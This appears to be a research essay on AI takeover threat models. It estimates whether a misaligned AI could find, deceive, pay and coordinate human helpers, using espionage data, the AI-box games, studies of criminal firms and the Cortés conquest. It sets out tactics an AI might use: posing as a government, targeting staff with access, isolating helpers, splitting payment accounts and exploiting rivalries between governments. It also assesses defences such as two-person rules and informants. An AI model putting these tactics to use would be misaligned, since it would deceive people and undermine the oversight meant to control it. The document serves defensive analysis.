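An AI that relies on unknowing helpers has to keep them from working out what is going on. Strange tasks make this harder, because they prompt questions and every answer has to fit the ones before it. Suspicion alone doesn't stop the AI, but people are much harder to use if they can test what it tells them instead of only asking whether it is true. The TaskRabbit worker was suspicious and solved the puzzle anyway, while Demir, who was also suspicious, could run the code and see what it did.

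Skilled people can often do such tests, and they tend to understand what they are making, as a chemist making a nerve agent usually would. Aum Shinrikyo could staff its production sites with ordinary members who didn't know what the sites were for, but it couldn't have hidden this from the scientists in charge. An AI might still get an expert's help by claiming that the work was defensive research for a government. The expert would know what the product was but be wrong about who had authorised it, and could discover the mistake by contacting that government.

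People can understand their work thoroughly without knowing what it will be used for. An electrician wiring a data centre does the same job whether the servers will run a shop's website or a misaligned AI. Skill therefore protects people much better against unknowingly helping to build a weapon than against unknowingly helping to provide power, computers or storage space, which have many innocent uses.

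The AI's risk of being exposed also grows with time. If a worker has a 1% chance each week of noticing something that gives the plan away, the chance of noticing over two years, or 104 weeks, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 65%. The weekly figure is only an illustration, and it wouldn't stay constant in practice. It might rise as the clues added up, or fall as the worker got used to things that had once seemed odd.

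Some people who realize they are helping a misaligned AI will carry on because they need the money or fear they are already in trouble. Christina Chapman similarly kept hosting laptops for North Korean workers although her messages mentioned the risk of federal prison. But once helpers know what they are doing, the AI depends on their willingness to help, which it had been trying to avoid.

These limits hardly affect case A, where one person runs one errand and never hears from the AI again. In case B, most of the thirty staff could stay unaware for two years if the site looked and behaved like an ordinary data centre. The legal owner would be much harder to fool because they have to answer to banks and officials.

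## From a share of humanity to the chance of finding a usable helper

If one person in a million would knowingly help a misaligned AI, that would be about 8,200 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. This is the calculation behind the claim that among billions of people, someone will help. But most plans need a helper who can do a particular job in a particular place, and there may be only a few hundred such people, or a few dozen.

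### The chance of at least one helper

If N people could provide the help and each would agree with probability p, the expected number of helpers is Np. If they decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, so the chance of finding at least one helper depends almost entirely on the expected number of helpers, Np. If that number is 0.1, the chance is about 10%. If it is 1, the chance is 63%, and if it is 3, the chance is 95%. With all of humanity to draw on, even a p of one in a billion would give a 99.97% chance.

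Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation can last once many people are able to destroy it. If E people can destroy it and each does so in any given year with probability P, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ. The median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos estimated E from a database of biomedical research, in which roughly 180,000 people had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. If each of them had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have a 50% chance of ending within 39 years.

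That calculation assumes that all 180,000 people could carry out the attack and that they decide independently of one another. The argument about an AI's helpers depends on the same two assumptions, and either can be false.

### Why N is seldom 8.2 billion

Sotos includes in E only people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. E would stay the same even if millions of other people wanted a nuclear war, because they couldn't start one.

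In case A, where the AI needs someone with a postal address to run one errand, N could be in the billions, but most other tasks rule out nearly everyone. Suppose an AI needs a technician who will knowingly keep its hidden software running at a commercial data centre for a year. The fractions below are only illustrative.

| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| World population | | 8.2 billion |
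| The AI can reach them | 1 in 2 | 4.1 billion |
| They are willing to do this task | 1 in 10,000 | 410,000 |
| They have the skill | 1 in 200 | 2,050 |
| They have access to a suitable site | 1 in 100 | About 20 |
| They keep going for a year | 1 in 5 | About 4 |

Only about four of the 410,000 willing people are usable. The chance of at least one is still 98%, but it is very sensitive to small errors in the fractions. If the true fraction at each of the last four stages were a third of the one shown, the expected number of helpers would be 0.05 and the chance of at least one about 5%. If each were three times as large, there would be more than 300 helpers. Nobody can estimate these fractions to within a factor of three, so the funnel is more useful for finding the stage that matters most than for predicting the result.

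Each fraction must be measured among the people who passed the previous stage, and it may be very different from the fraction for the general public. Background checks could make willing people rarer among those with access. But successionists may be more common than average among people who work on AI, who also have the most useful skills. If so, multiplying rates for the general public would give too low a number.

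A sensible AI would change the order of these stages, first using professional profiles and staff lists to identify the 205,000 people who have both the skill and the access. One in 50,000 of those would be willing and would keep going, so the AI would need about 50,000 approaches per helper. If it instead asked all 4.1 billion people to find four helpers, it would need about a billion approaches for each one. Even with the shorter list, any of the people it approached could report it.

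### Small pools

When a plan needs someone in a particular position, N may be no larger than one department, so the chance of finding a helper depends heavily on p.

| p | At least one of 20 people | At least one of 300 | At least one of 10,000 | Both of two named people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | Almost 100% | 0.0001% |
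| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 63% | 0.000001% |

If each of an organisation's 300 employees has a 99% chance of refusing to help a misaligned AI, and any one of them could do what it needs, the chance that at least one is willing is 95%. Giving only 20 of them the necessary access would reduce that chance to 18%. The result depends on Np, where N is the number of people with access and p is the chance that each would agree. Cutting N to a fifteenth therefore helps about as much as cutting p to a fifteenth, and is probably much easier.

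A plan may need one person from each of several pools. Suppose it requires any one of 300 technicians and any one of 20 administrators, and p is 1% for both groups. The chance of finding a helper is 95% among the technicians and 18% among the administrators, so the chance of finding both is about 17%. The smaller pool largely determines the result, so an assessor should look for the position in the plan that the fewest people hold.

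When an AI needs only one person's help, the danger remains even if everyone means well. If ten administrators could each release an AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good for humanity, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several altruistic people can each act alone on their own judgement, they will act more often than is best. This supports the worry that employees might release an AI because they mistakenly believe it shares their values.

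### Two-person rules

A two-person rule, like the one armed forces use for nuclear weapons, requires two authorised people to act together. A misaligned AI would then need both of them to help, rather than either one. If each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 0.01%.

The protection is much weaker if willing people can choose their partners. In a staff of 300 with p at 1%, the chance that at least two people are willing is 80%. If those two can arrange to work the same shift, the rule lowers the AI's chance only from 95% to 80%. If the organisation instead divides its staff at random into 150 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair has two willing members is about 1.5%.

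Changing the pairs regularly makes it more likely that two willing people will eventually work together. Suppose that three of the 300 are willing and that the organisation draws new pairs every day. Two of the three will be paired on about one day in 100, so the chance that this happens at least once in 100 days is 63%. A patient AI could wait for that day. Fixed pairs avoid this problem, but partners who work together for years may become friends, which makes it easier for one to win over the other.

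Two-person rules also do little against deception. A guard who would never knowingly help an AI may still obey a convincing forged order from head office. If 90% of guards would obey, two guards deciding independently would both obey 81% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because a forgery good enough to fool one guard is likely to fool the other. The rule works better if each guard has to confirm the order separately with someone they know.

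### When people's decisions are linked

People who work together often have the same training, read the same news and hold similar beliefs about AI, so their decisions may not be independent. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2% for everyone or zero for everyone, perhaps because nobody knows whether a certain argument works on people in that profession. The average is still 1%, but the chance of finding a willing person among 300 falls from 95% to about 50%, because half the time there is nobody to find.

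Even with a million people, the chance would still be 50%. The claim that someone will always help therefore depends on people being different from one another as well as numerous. It is safe to assume such differences across humanity as a whole, since people differ about almost everything, but less safe to assume them among 300 people whom an employer has selected and trained in the same way.

For a pool of 20, the link lowers the chance only from 18% to 17%. A pool this small is unlikely to contain more than one willing person anyway, so it makes little difference whether willing people tend to occur together.

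Differences in how likely people are to agree raise the chance of finding at least one helper. If three of the 300 would certainly agree and the others never would, the average is again 1%, but the chance of at least one helper is 100%. Sotos writes that letting P vary around an average always makes a civilisation's survival less likely, and gives the example of one person who is certain to act. That is true when P differs from person to person, but if everyone has the same P and we are unsure what it is, survival is more likely than if P were known to equal the average.

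Two-person rules are also weaker than they look when people's decisions are linked. If two particular people each have an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 0.01%. If p is instead equally likely to be 2% or zero for everyone, the average is still 1%, but the chance that both agree doubles to 0.02%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that p is 10% and it is otherwise zero, the average is again 1%, but the chance that both agree rises to 0.1%. One guard may also recruit the other. If the guard whom the AI approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing and then a 30% chance of persuading a colleague, the AI succeeds 0.3% of the time, thirty times as often as with two guards who decide independently.

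### What espionage suggests about p

Spies are probably the closest real parallel to people who are in a position to help a misaligned AI and knowingly do so. A US Defense Department research centre has collected cases of espionage by Americans for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them, including attempts and some cases that never led to a conviction.

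Of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, 50 are known to have held a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2011) cites an official estimate of about 4.2 million cleared people in 1983. That is one known spy for every 84,000 cleared people over the decade.

The rate was lower between 1990 and 2015, when only 37 people with clearances are known to have begun spying. The number of cleared people fell to about 3.2 million in 1993 and peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016). If the cleared population averaged four million, there was one known spy for every 280,000 cleared people per decade. The older counts are rough because the government didn't publish a precise tally until 2011, but errors in them matter much less than the spies nobody has caught.

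At the 1980s rate, about one cleared person in 42,000 would become a known spy over a 20-year career. The chance that a pool of 300 contained at least one would be 0.7%, compared with 95% when p is 1%. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more cases that are secret or undiscovered. If there were ten times as many spies as are known, the chance would be 7%, and if there were a hundred times as many, it would be 51%. So a p of 1% for positioned people is pessimistic if we go by known spies, but we can't rule it out.

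These rates also differ from p because most cleared people have probably never received an offer to spy. Of the people in Herbig's study who began after 1990, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited, 16 of them by foreign intelligence services. No public source gives the number of Americans those services approached. If they approached 1,600, their success rate would be 1%, and if they approached 160,000, it would be 0.01%. Intelligence services choose their targets carefully, so their success rate would overstate p for an AI that contacted everyone on a staff list.

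An AI in hiding would lose most of the volunteers. People who volunteered to spy for a foreign government knew where to find it, and they most commonly began by contacting an embassy. A misaligned AI can't advertise for traitors without revealing that it exists, unless it pretends to be someone else.

The FBI's undercover operations suggest that such a pretence can work. Robert Hoffman, a submariner who had recently retired from the US Navy, attracted the FBI's attention with posts about a trip to Belarus. An undercover agent courted him, mostly online, for five months. He then received a letter from "Vladimir" asking for technical help in return for money, and agreed within hours, thinking he was helping Russia. An AI could write the same letter. But the FBI had picked a man who was already behaving suspiciously, so we can infer little about other sailors from his quick answer.

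### Motives, access and accomplices

Money was the only or main motive for 25 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990. For another 24 it was loyalty to a foreign country or cause, for ten it was resentment, usually about work, and for seven it was a wish to please someone. An AI could exploit money, resentment and affection directly, but it could use loyalty to Cuba or China only by posing as that country's agent. Of the 50 spies whose payment is known, 34 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first.

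The same group gives a rough check on the last stage of the funnel. The authorities stopped 19 of the 67 before they passed on any information, but 34, or about half, kept spying for at least a year. That is much higher than the one in five in the data-centre example. However, the study would probably miss anyone who agreed to spy but backed out the next day, as well as anyone who was never caught.

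The official number of people with access can be too high or too low. On 1 October 2019, 4.24 million people were eligible for access to US secrets, but only 2.95 million had it, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Each secret was open to only a fraction of them. But 62 of the 209 people in Herbig's study had no clearance when they began spying. Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a company that transcribed government documents, took home classified pages that he was supposed to destroy. An assessor who counts only authorised staff would miss people like him.

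Another 21 of the 62 worked with an accomplice who had access, which is evidence that willingness can spread between people who know each other. Of the 27 who began after 1990, eight were recruited by friends and three by relatives. Marta Velazquez, a Cuban agent, recruited her fellow student Ana Montes, who later became the top Cuba expert at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba together for 30 years. These cases show why an organisation that relies on a two-person rule should avoid pairing friends or relatives, although these people weren't trying to get past such a rule.

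### One gatekeeper and a pretended AI

The espionage figures don't measure how well an AI could persuade a particular person who has resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky played the AI himself to try to show that such a person could be persuaded. In his AI-box game, one player pretends to be an AI confined to a computer, and the other is a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into it doesn't count.

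Yudkowsky gives his results in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. His first two opponents had said that they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them. Both let him out, though they stood to gain $10 and $20 by refusing. After people began offering thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He has kept the conversations secret, saying only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

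Three wins in five games refute the claim that no human could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, but we can learn very little from them about how often it would work. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the results would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were people interested enough in the question to play, and for the later games Yudkowsky accepted only people who could afford to lose their money. Nobody else has seen what he said, so we also can't judge whether it would work on someone guarding a real AI.

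Other players' results are just as hard to interpret. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage called winning "a lot easier than most people assume". Tuxedage then played two more games, partly to see whether a victory had been luck, and lost both.

*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a gatekeeper who won by behaving like a bureaucrat. The gatekeeper kept saying that rules forbade the AI's suggestions, or left to "check with" a colleague and came back with questions. These delays used up most of the AI player's time. But the gatekeeper still gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones. An AI might do a great deal with concessions like these even if nobody formally released it.

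The game leaves out advantages that both sides would have in reality. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, think about it overnight and ask colleagues for advice, and would have far more to lose than a bet. A real AI could offer real money, lie about what it was asking for, and keep trying for months.

It might also argue better than Yudkowsky. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), volunteers chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text, so they had to write their replies during the conversation. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts. This is much stronger evidence about persuasion than the AI-box games, but changing someone's mind in a conversation is easier than getting a guard to break a rule they know is there to stop exactly this.

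If an AI could persuade a single gatekeeper 60% of the time, requiring two independent gatekeepers to agree would reduce its chance to 36%, and requiring three would reduce it to 22%. A two-person rule would be far less effective against such an AI than it is when p is 1%. The gatekeepers would need to hear the AI's case separately, because one who had already agreed could help persuade the other.

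## What it costs to coordinate helpers

An AI that has found willing helpers still has to tell each one what to do, pay them, check their work, replace those who leave and keep them from getting in each other's way. It must do this in secret, but the meetings, records and regular contact that help a group work well also make it easier to find. If these difficulties grow faster than the group does, a plan that needs thirty people can fail even though thousands would be willing to join.

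### Why illegal firms stay small

In the mid-1970s the economist Peter Reuter and his colleague Jonathan Rubinstein studied three illegal businesses in New York: bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game, an unlicensed lottery. Reuter used police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), he concluded that these markets consisted of small firms, many marginal and short-lived. Officials had believed that the Mafia controlled such businesses through violence and corruption. One group tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking but failed because it couldn't identify and coerce all its competitors.

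In the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), Reuter explained why he expected to find the same in other cities. An illegal firm can't enforce a contract in court, the police can seize its property, and everyone who works for it risks prison. Employees are the greatest danger to the owner because they know the most and can trade what they know for a lighter sentence. The owner therefore splits up the work so that few people know who he is or what he plans next. Employees also endanger one another, so the more of them work in one place, the more pay each will want.

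The owner can buy loyalty with high wages, enforce it through fear or hire relatives. Using fear also raises wages, because people want extra pay to work where they might suffer for somebody else's disloyalty. Relatives cost little to keep loyal, but the owner has only a few of them.

Illegal firms also find it hard to grow. Outsiders won't lend to a business that has no audited accounts and whose owner may go to prison, so it has to expand out of its own profits. The business often ends when its founder leaves, because customers are loyal to the agents they deal with rather than to the firm. Managers find it difficult to supervise staff when everyone works in hiding, and the staff are often unreliable. One undercover policeman said he rose quickly in a numbers operation because he turned up on time.

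Reuter showed that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, but he didn't calculate a maximum size. The obstacles also vary between trades. For example, a heroin importer who doubles his money with each deal hardly needs a lender.

### The price of secrecy

In 2007 the criminologists Morselli, Giguère and Petit described what they called the efficiency/security trade-off. Members of a covert network who are in frequent contact can act quickly, but the police might notice any of those contacts. The researchers compared a profit-driven network with an ideological one and argued that people who want quick profits will accept more exposure, while terrorists preparing a single attack can work slowly and stay hidden. According to Manzi and Calderoni's *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026), later studies don't consistently support such a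 sharp division between criminals and terrorists, though the same tension appears in both kinds of group.

Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency by simulating drug-trafficking groups over five years, using data from a large police investigation in Naples. Some groups favoured secrecy, some favoured efficiency and some were in between. Efficient groups did better when the police made few arrests, and secretive ones were more likely to survive when the police made many. This is partly a result of the model's design, which makes efficient groups more visible and has secretive ones stay hidden by limiting their scale.

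A misaligned AI would probably have to operate in secret because it might not survive the search that followed its discovery, whereas a drug gang can lose ten members and carry on. If secrecy limits the size of the AI's operation as it does in the simulation, the AI could have helpers run errands and perhaps a hidden site, but it couldn't coordinate a workforce of millions.

Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A study quoted in *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?* (Schneier, 2009) found that dividing terrorist conspiracies into compartments slowed learning, because information didn't pass from one compartment to another. Groups without compartments had trouble learning too, because the people who prepared an attack also carried it out.

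Contact with distant leaders may be a handicap. *Success, Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) found that plots tied to Al Qaeda's senior leaders succeeded only half the time, while plots by sympathisers with no direct connection to the organisation were much more likely to succeed. Communication with the leaders may have exposed the plots, but the leaders may also have attempted harder ones. An AI couldn't just leave its sympathisers to act alone, because the parts of a takeover have to be coordinated.

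### Why believe the AI's promise?

Criminals can't sue each other, but they can refuse to do business again with someone who cheated them. A helper who expects a reward after a takeover can't even do that, a difficulty known as a commitment problem.

1. The AI needs help now and offers a reward for when it is in control.
2. Once it is in control, it already has what it wanted from the helper, so it gains nothing by paying.
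3. No court, government or rival can make it pay.
4. An AI that intended to break its promise would make the same offer as one that intended to keep it.
5. The offer therefore gives the helper little reason to expect the reward.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Carl Shulman suggests that an AI might reply that it would give up little by treating its helpers well afterwards. That is plausible, since an AI that controlled the world could make one person rich with a tiny fraction of its resources. But this only removes a reason to break the promise, and the helper also needs to know that the AI has some reason to keep it.

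The AI could also make the reward enormous. Let w be the chance that it wins, h the chance that it would then keep its word, V the value of the reward, and c the cost of helping in dollars, including the risk of prison. Leaving everything else aside, the helper expects to gain if w × h × V is greater than c. If w is 10%, h is 5% and V is $10 million, the promise is worth $50,000. By this calculation, a large enough promise can outweigh deep distrust, but a swindler can promise any amount, so a sensible person will become more suspicious as the offer grows.

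The calculation also leaves out the harm the takeover would do to the helper. People who think the AI will win with or without them may disregard this harm, because they expect to suffer it anyway and can only hope that helping will get them better treatment. Shulman imagines the AI making this argument to governments, telling each one that another will take the deal if it refuses. The argument is less convincing to a guard who knows the plan depends on him, because he can prevent the harm by refusing.

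Shulman acknowledges that there would be "trust issues", and suggests that the AI could offer some benefits that are immediate and easy to check. The two sides could then make a series of small, low-risk exchanges. This works as long as both sides want another exchange, but it doesn't protect the helper in the last one, when the AI gains permanent control and no longer needs to trade. A helper would refuse that exchange if they knew it was the last, but they may not be able to tell.

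By the same reasoning, an AI's promises in case C would probably be most believable while it still relied on human workers, because it would have a reason to treat them well for as long as it needed them. That could be decades if Lee is right, or only a few years if Cotra is right.

Escrow can solve the problem for smaller jobs. A third party holds the money and releases it when the work is complete. Mehta and Deshkumar report that RentAHuman does this. Escrow also protects the AI from a worker who takes the money and disappears. But the third party must be able to tell whether the worker did the job, and a legitimate escrow service won't knowingly hold a bribe. Escrow also can't guarantee a reward after a takeover, because the AI would then control the third party too.

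| Arrangement | What the helper must trust | Help it can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per task | That the next payment will arrive | Errands, and longer work paid for in small amounts |
| Escrow | The third party, until it pays out | Larger jobs that look legal and are easy to check |
| Favour after a takeover | The AI, when nobody can hold it to its word | Knowing help, mainly from people who expect it to win anyway or already trust it |

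People can also be paid per task to commit crimes, as the arson cases show, but this kind of payment works poorly for getting someone with the necessary access to commit a single irreversible act. An administrator who could go to prison for life will want a very large sum in advance, and may then keep the money and do nothing.

### What changes when the organiser is an AI

An AI could avoid several of the difficulties that keep illegal firms small. It wouldn't have to trust a few overworked managers, because it could assign a separate copy of itself to each helper. The copies could recruit and supervise in parallel, in any language and at any hour, and could watch much of the work through a phone camera. The organisation also wouldn't depend on a founder who could be imprisoned. The AI might not need lenders either, since it could steal cryptocurrency. Shulman points out that North Korea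 already raises money this way.

The AI could also keep its helpers from knowing each other. Krook compares such an AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. Thirty people who all know each other have 435 connections between them (30 × 29 ÷ 2). If each person knows only the AI, there are thirty connections, and an arrested helper can't name any of the others.

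Keeping helpers separate need not slow learning in such a network. Copies of the AI can share one helper's discovery with each other and use it to help all the other helpers within seconds, even though the helpers never meet. But the AI still depends on honest reports, and a helper paid by the task has a reason to exaggerate.

This arrangement suits separate errands much better than work that people do together. The AI could hide the purpose of the site from the electricians and cooling engineers in case B, but they would still meet every day, compare what they had heard and probably become friends.

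Copies of one system would also be less independent as supervisors than thirty human managers. An excuse that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so helpers who cheat may go undetected everywhere at once. A mistake in the plan could be just as hard to notice, since each copy would tend to find the same reasoning convincing.

### Traces that lead back to the centre

When everyone in a network deals with the same AI, investigators can look for links between them. Helpers who have never heard of one another may have followed instructions with the same odd phrasing or received money from the same account. Anyone who gets access to that account can find the others who were paid from it.

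Suppose forty helpers share one payment account, and each has an independent 2% chance of being investigated for some unrelated reason, as Aum's leaders were over a land purchase. The chance that at least one is investigated is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If investigators could then trace everyone who used the account, the AI would lose about 22 helpers on average. It would lose about seven if the helpers were split into four groups of ten with nothing linking the groups, and fewer than one if each helper had a separate account.

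Keeping the accounts separate creates its own difficulties. Forty accounts need forty identities that can pass a bank's checks. If the AI steals all the money in one theft or earns it all through one company, the accounts still have a common source.

Computing power may be harder to disperse. Shulman gives the example of a model that takes up 80 terabytes, when the leading chips at the time of the interview had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. An AI would need 500 to 1,000 chips to hold the whole model in that memory. He considers large server farms relatively easy to identify and attack, particularly early on. The AI could supervise helpers through smaller models trained to imitate the large one, but these models would lack some of its abilities.

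Finding one centre might not be enough to stop the AI. When police arrest the head of a drug gang, the gang loses his knowledge and contacts, but an AI with copies elsewhere might lose only some equipment. The traces are most useful if they lead to every copy or show the authorities that they are dealing with an AI and not an ordinary fraud.

### Hidden employment

Reuter's reasons why illegal firms stay small apply to firms whose business is itself illegal. Running a data centre is legal, so an AI that ran one through a front company could enforce contracts, show audited accounts, borrow money and advertise for staff. The employees wouldn't have to trust an AI to pay their wages, because a court would make the company pay them.

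The evidence about criminal organisations is a strong objection to plans that need a large group of knowing helpers. It is a much weaker objection to plans that rely on employees who don't know they are helping a misaligned AI, since legal firms with thousands of staff are common.

To get these advantages, a front company has to keep records and admit inspectors, which makes it easier to trace than a cash payment to a stranger. If it tells employees to ignore a safety alarm or lie to the police, it has the same problems as a criminal firm, and the further problem that its staff never agreed to take such risks.

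### Open allies and the conquest of Mexico

An AI could also openly offer an alliance to people who want its help for their own reasons. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses this conquest, along with Pizarro's in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's around the Indian Ocean, in an essay for AI Impacts. He estimates that Cortés attacked the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so roughly 99% of the army was local.

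Kokotajlo infers that a small force can conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. In his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Shulman also uses the conquistadors to argue that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

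Allies of this kind are easier to coordinate because they are already organised. Cortés didn't have to recruit and train tens of thousands of warriors one by one, because his allies brought their own. An AI that reached an agreement with a government could similarly gain the use of its army, power stations and workforce. The number of helpers would then depend on a few leaders' decisions rather than on how many ordinary people would agree. There are only about 200 governments, but an agreement with one could bring in millions of people who never chose to help an AI.

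Shulman thinks countries that have fallen behind their rivals in AI are the most likely to accept a deal, and might provide workers and server farms in return for technology. Patel, who interviewed him, doubted that any government would be so stupid, though he could imagine an AI deceiving one by posing as a human criminal group. Shulman also argues that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each one more powerful. As an example, he cites the initial invasions of the two Iraq wars, in which American forces with better-targeted weapons inflicted about 100 times as many losses as they suffered.

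### Do historians support the analogy?

Kokotajlo warns in his essay that he is not a historian. He read several history books afterwards and says they didn't change his overall view. Specialists' work supports his point about local allies but gives them a more active part in events.

In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo considers the city-state of Tlaxcala the most important of Spain's allies. It had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and it fought the Spaniards before joining them. Its leaders saw a chance to overturn the existing order in their favour, but they misjudged what an alliance with Spain would mean. They did so because powerful cities in the region usually taxed their subjects without trying to control their politics or religion, whereas Spain wanted to rule directly.

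The historian Matthew Restall goes further, calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples but didn't engineer the victory, according to HistoryNet. Kirkus Reviews says he describes a messy war in which many groups settled old scores. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo gives Spanish cunning too much credit. An AI might need less diplomatic skill than Kokotajlo supposes, but it would depend much more on finding a conflict that was already close to breaking out.

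Disease also complicates the comparison. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during the war, and Kokotajlo accepts that it may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies afterwards. But he doesn't think it explains the conquests as a group, since it played no part in Afonso's.

The allies' fate also bears on the commitment problem. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala did better than this suggests, since it remained partly self-governing for the rest of the sixteenth century, but it had to keep arguing for its privileges. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes a painted record that Tlaxcala sent to the Spanish Crown when it asked to be excused from tribute in recognition of its military help. Another illustrated history, which a Tlaxcaltec historian took to the king, shows local people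 welcoming Cortés with turkeys and leaves out the fighting.

Tlaxcala could only petition Spain for rewards, since it had no way to force Spain to grant them. But its soldiers were still useful to Spain, and they went on helping it in wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. An AI would have a similar reason to keep its promises while it still needed an ally's workers or territory, but not once robots could replace them.

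An open ally doesn't have to keep the AI secret, but it needs a political reason to join. Tlaxcala joined the Spanish against a powerful nearby enemy, with little idea of what Spanish rule would be like. A government today would have to fear a rival more than it feared the AI, or believe it could control the AI after winning. The AI would also have to survive the reaction of every other government, any of which might attack its server farms as soon as they learned of the alliance. An AI that depends on a few such sites is therefore unlikely to seek open allies until it has somewhere safer to run or can protect itself with weapons.

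## Informants, and how the chances combine

An AI that isn't ready to recruit openly has to do it in secret, and anyone it approaches may report it. The reasoning that someone among billions will help therefore also applies to informants. If one person in a million would help and another one in a million would report it effectively, the AI has as many potential informants as potential helpers. If it keeps asking, it will eventually meet both, so its success depends on how many helpers it gains before an informant stops it.

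### Helpers before the first report

Suppose each person the AI approaches agrees to help with probability p, makes an effective report with probability r, and otherwise ignores the offer. People who ignore the offer only delay the AI, so we can leave them out. Among the rest, the share who help is p ÷ (p + r), which is the chance that the AI gains a helper before anyone effectively reports it. The odds are the same for each additional helper, so the chance of gaining k helpers before the first effective report is (p ÷ (p + r))ᵏ.

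| p | r | One helper | Ten helpers | Thirty helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | One in 60 million | Practically zero |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 39% | 6% |

An AI that approaches people at random, and gets five effective reports for every helper, will probably fail to find even one helper in time. It does much better if it can pick out people who are likely to agree, which raises p to 20%, or if the authorities ignore most reports, which lowers r to 0.1%. With either change alone, its chance of gaining ten helpers is still below 50%.

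The number of people in the world doesn't appear in the formula. A larger population lets the AI keep asking for longer, but each new approach carries the same risk as the last. On average, the AI will provoke r ÷ p effective reports for every helper it gains, so if a plan needs k helpers and k × r ÷ p is much above one, someone will probably make an effective report before the AI has them all.

A small r can therefore be enough to stop an AI if p is even smaller. In the search for a data-centre technician, the AI needed about 50,000 approaches per helper, so p was 0.002%. If one person in 10,000 made an effective report, the AI would have a 17% chance of finding a single technician before the first such report.

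The request affects r as well as p. People have little to report about an innocent errand, but an open request to betray an employer alarms many of those who refuse. r includes only reports that somebody acts on, so it can be much lower than the share of people who report. If 10% of people report an approach and the authorities act on 5% of the reports, r is 0.5%.

### How often tips expose plots and frauds

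Nobody has measured r for approaches by an AI. Records of terrorism and fraud show how often reports expose a secret plan, but they contain much less information about people who could have reported one and didn't.

In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. The authorities stopped 68 of them before the attack, and members of the public provided the first clue in 20 of those. In 12 cases, the plotters gave themselves away by asking an undercover agent or an informant to take part. These 12 are the closest parallel to an AI that approaches the wrong person, and they suggest that the authorities could raise r by having officers pose as people an AI might want to recruit.

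Tips from ordinary people were less important in the 121 plots covered by *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a study from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Government surveillance and informants were the main reason for about 65% of the disruptions, and tips from the community or family for 17%. An AI that communicates only through encrypted messages might avoid much of this surveillance, but the person reading the messages could still inform on it.

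Plotters who didn't recruit anyone have done better. START found that people who acted without outside guidance or fellow conspirators had at least some success in 63% of cases, although such people were rare. In Strom and colleagues' data, nearly 30% of plots by single individuals reached the point of attack, compared with 16% of plots by groups. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. Only 92 people were involved in these 74 incidents, so most of them must have acted alone, without asking anyone to join.

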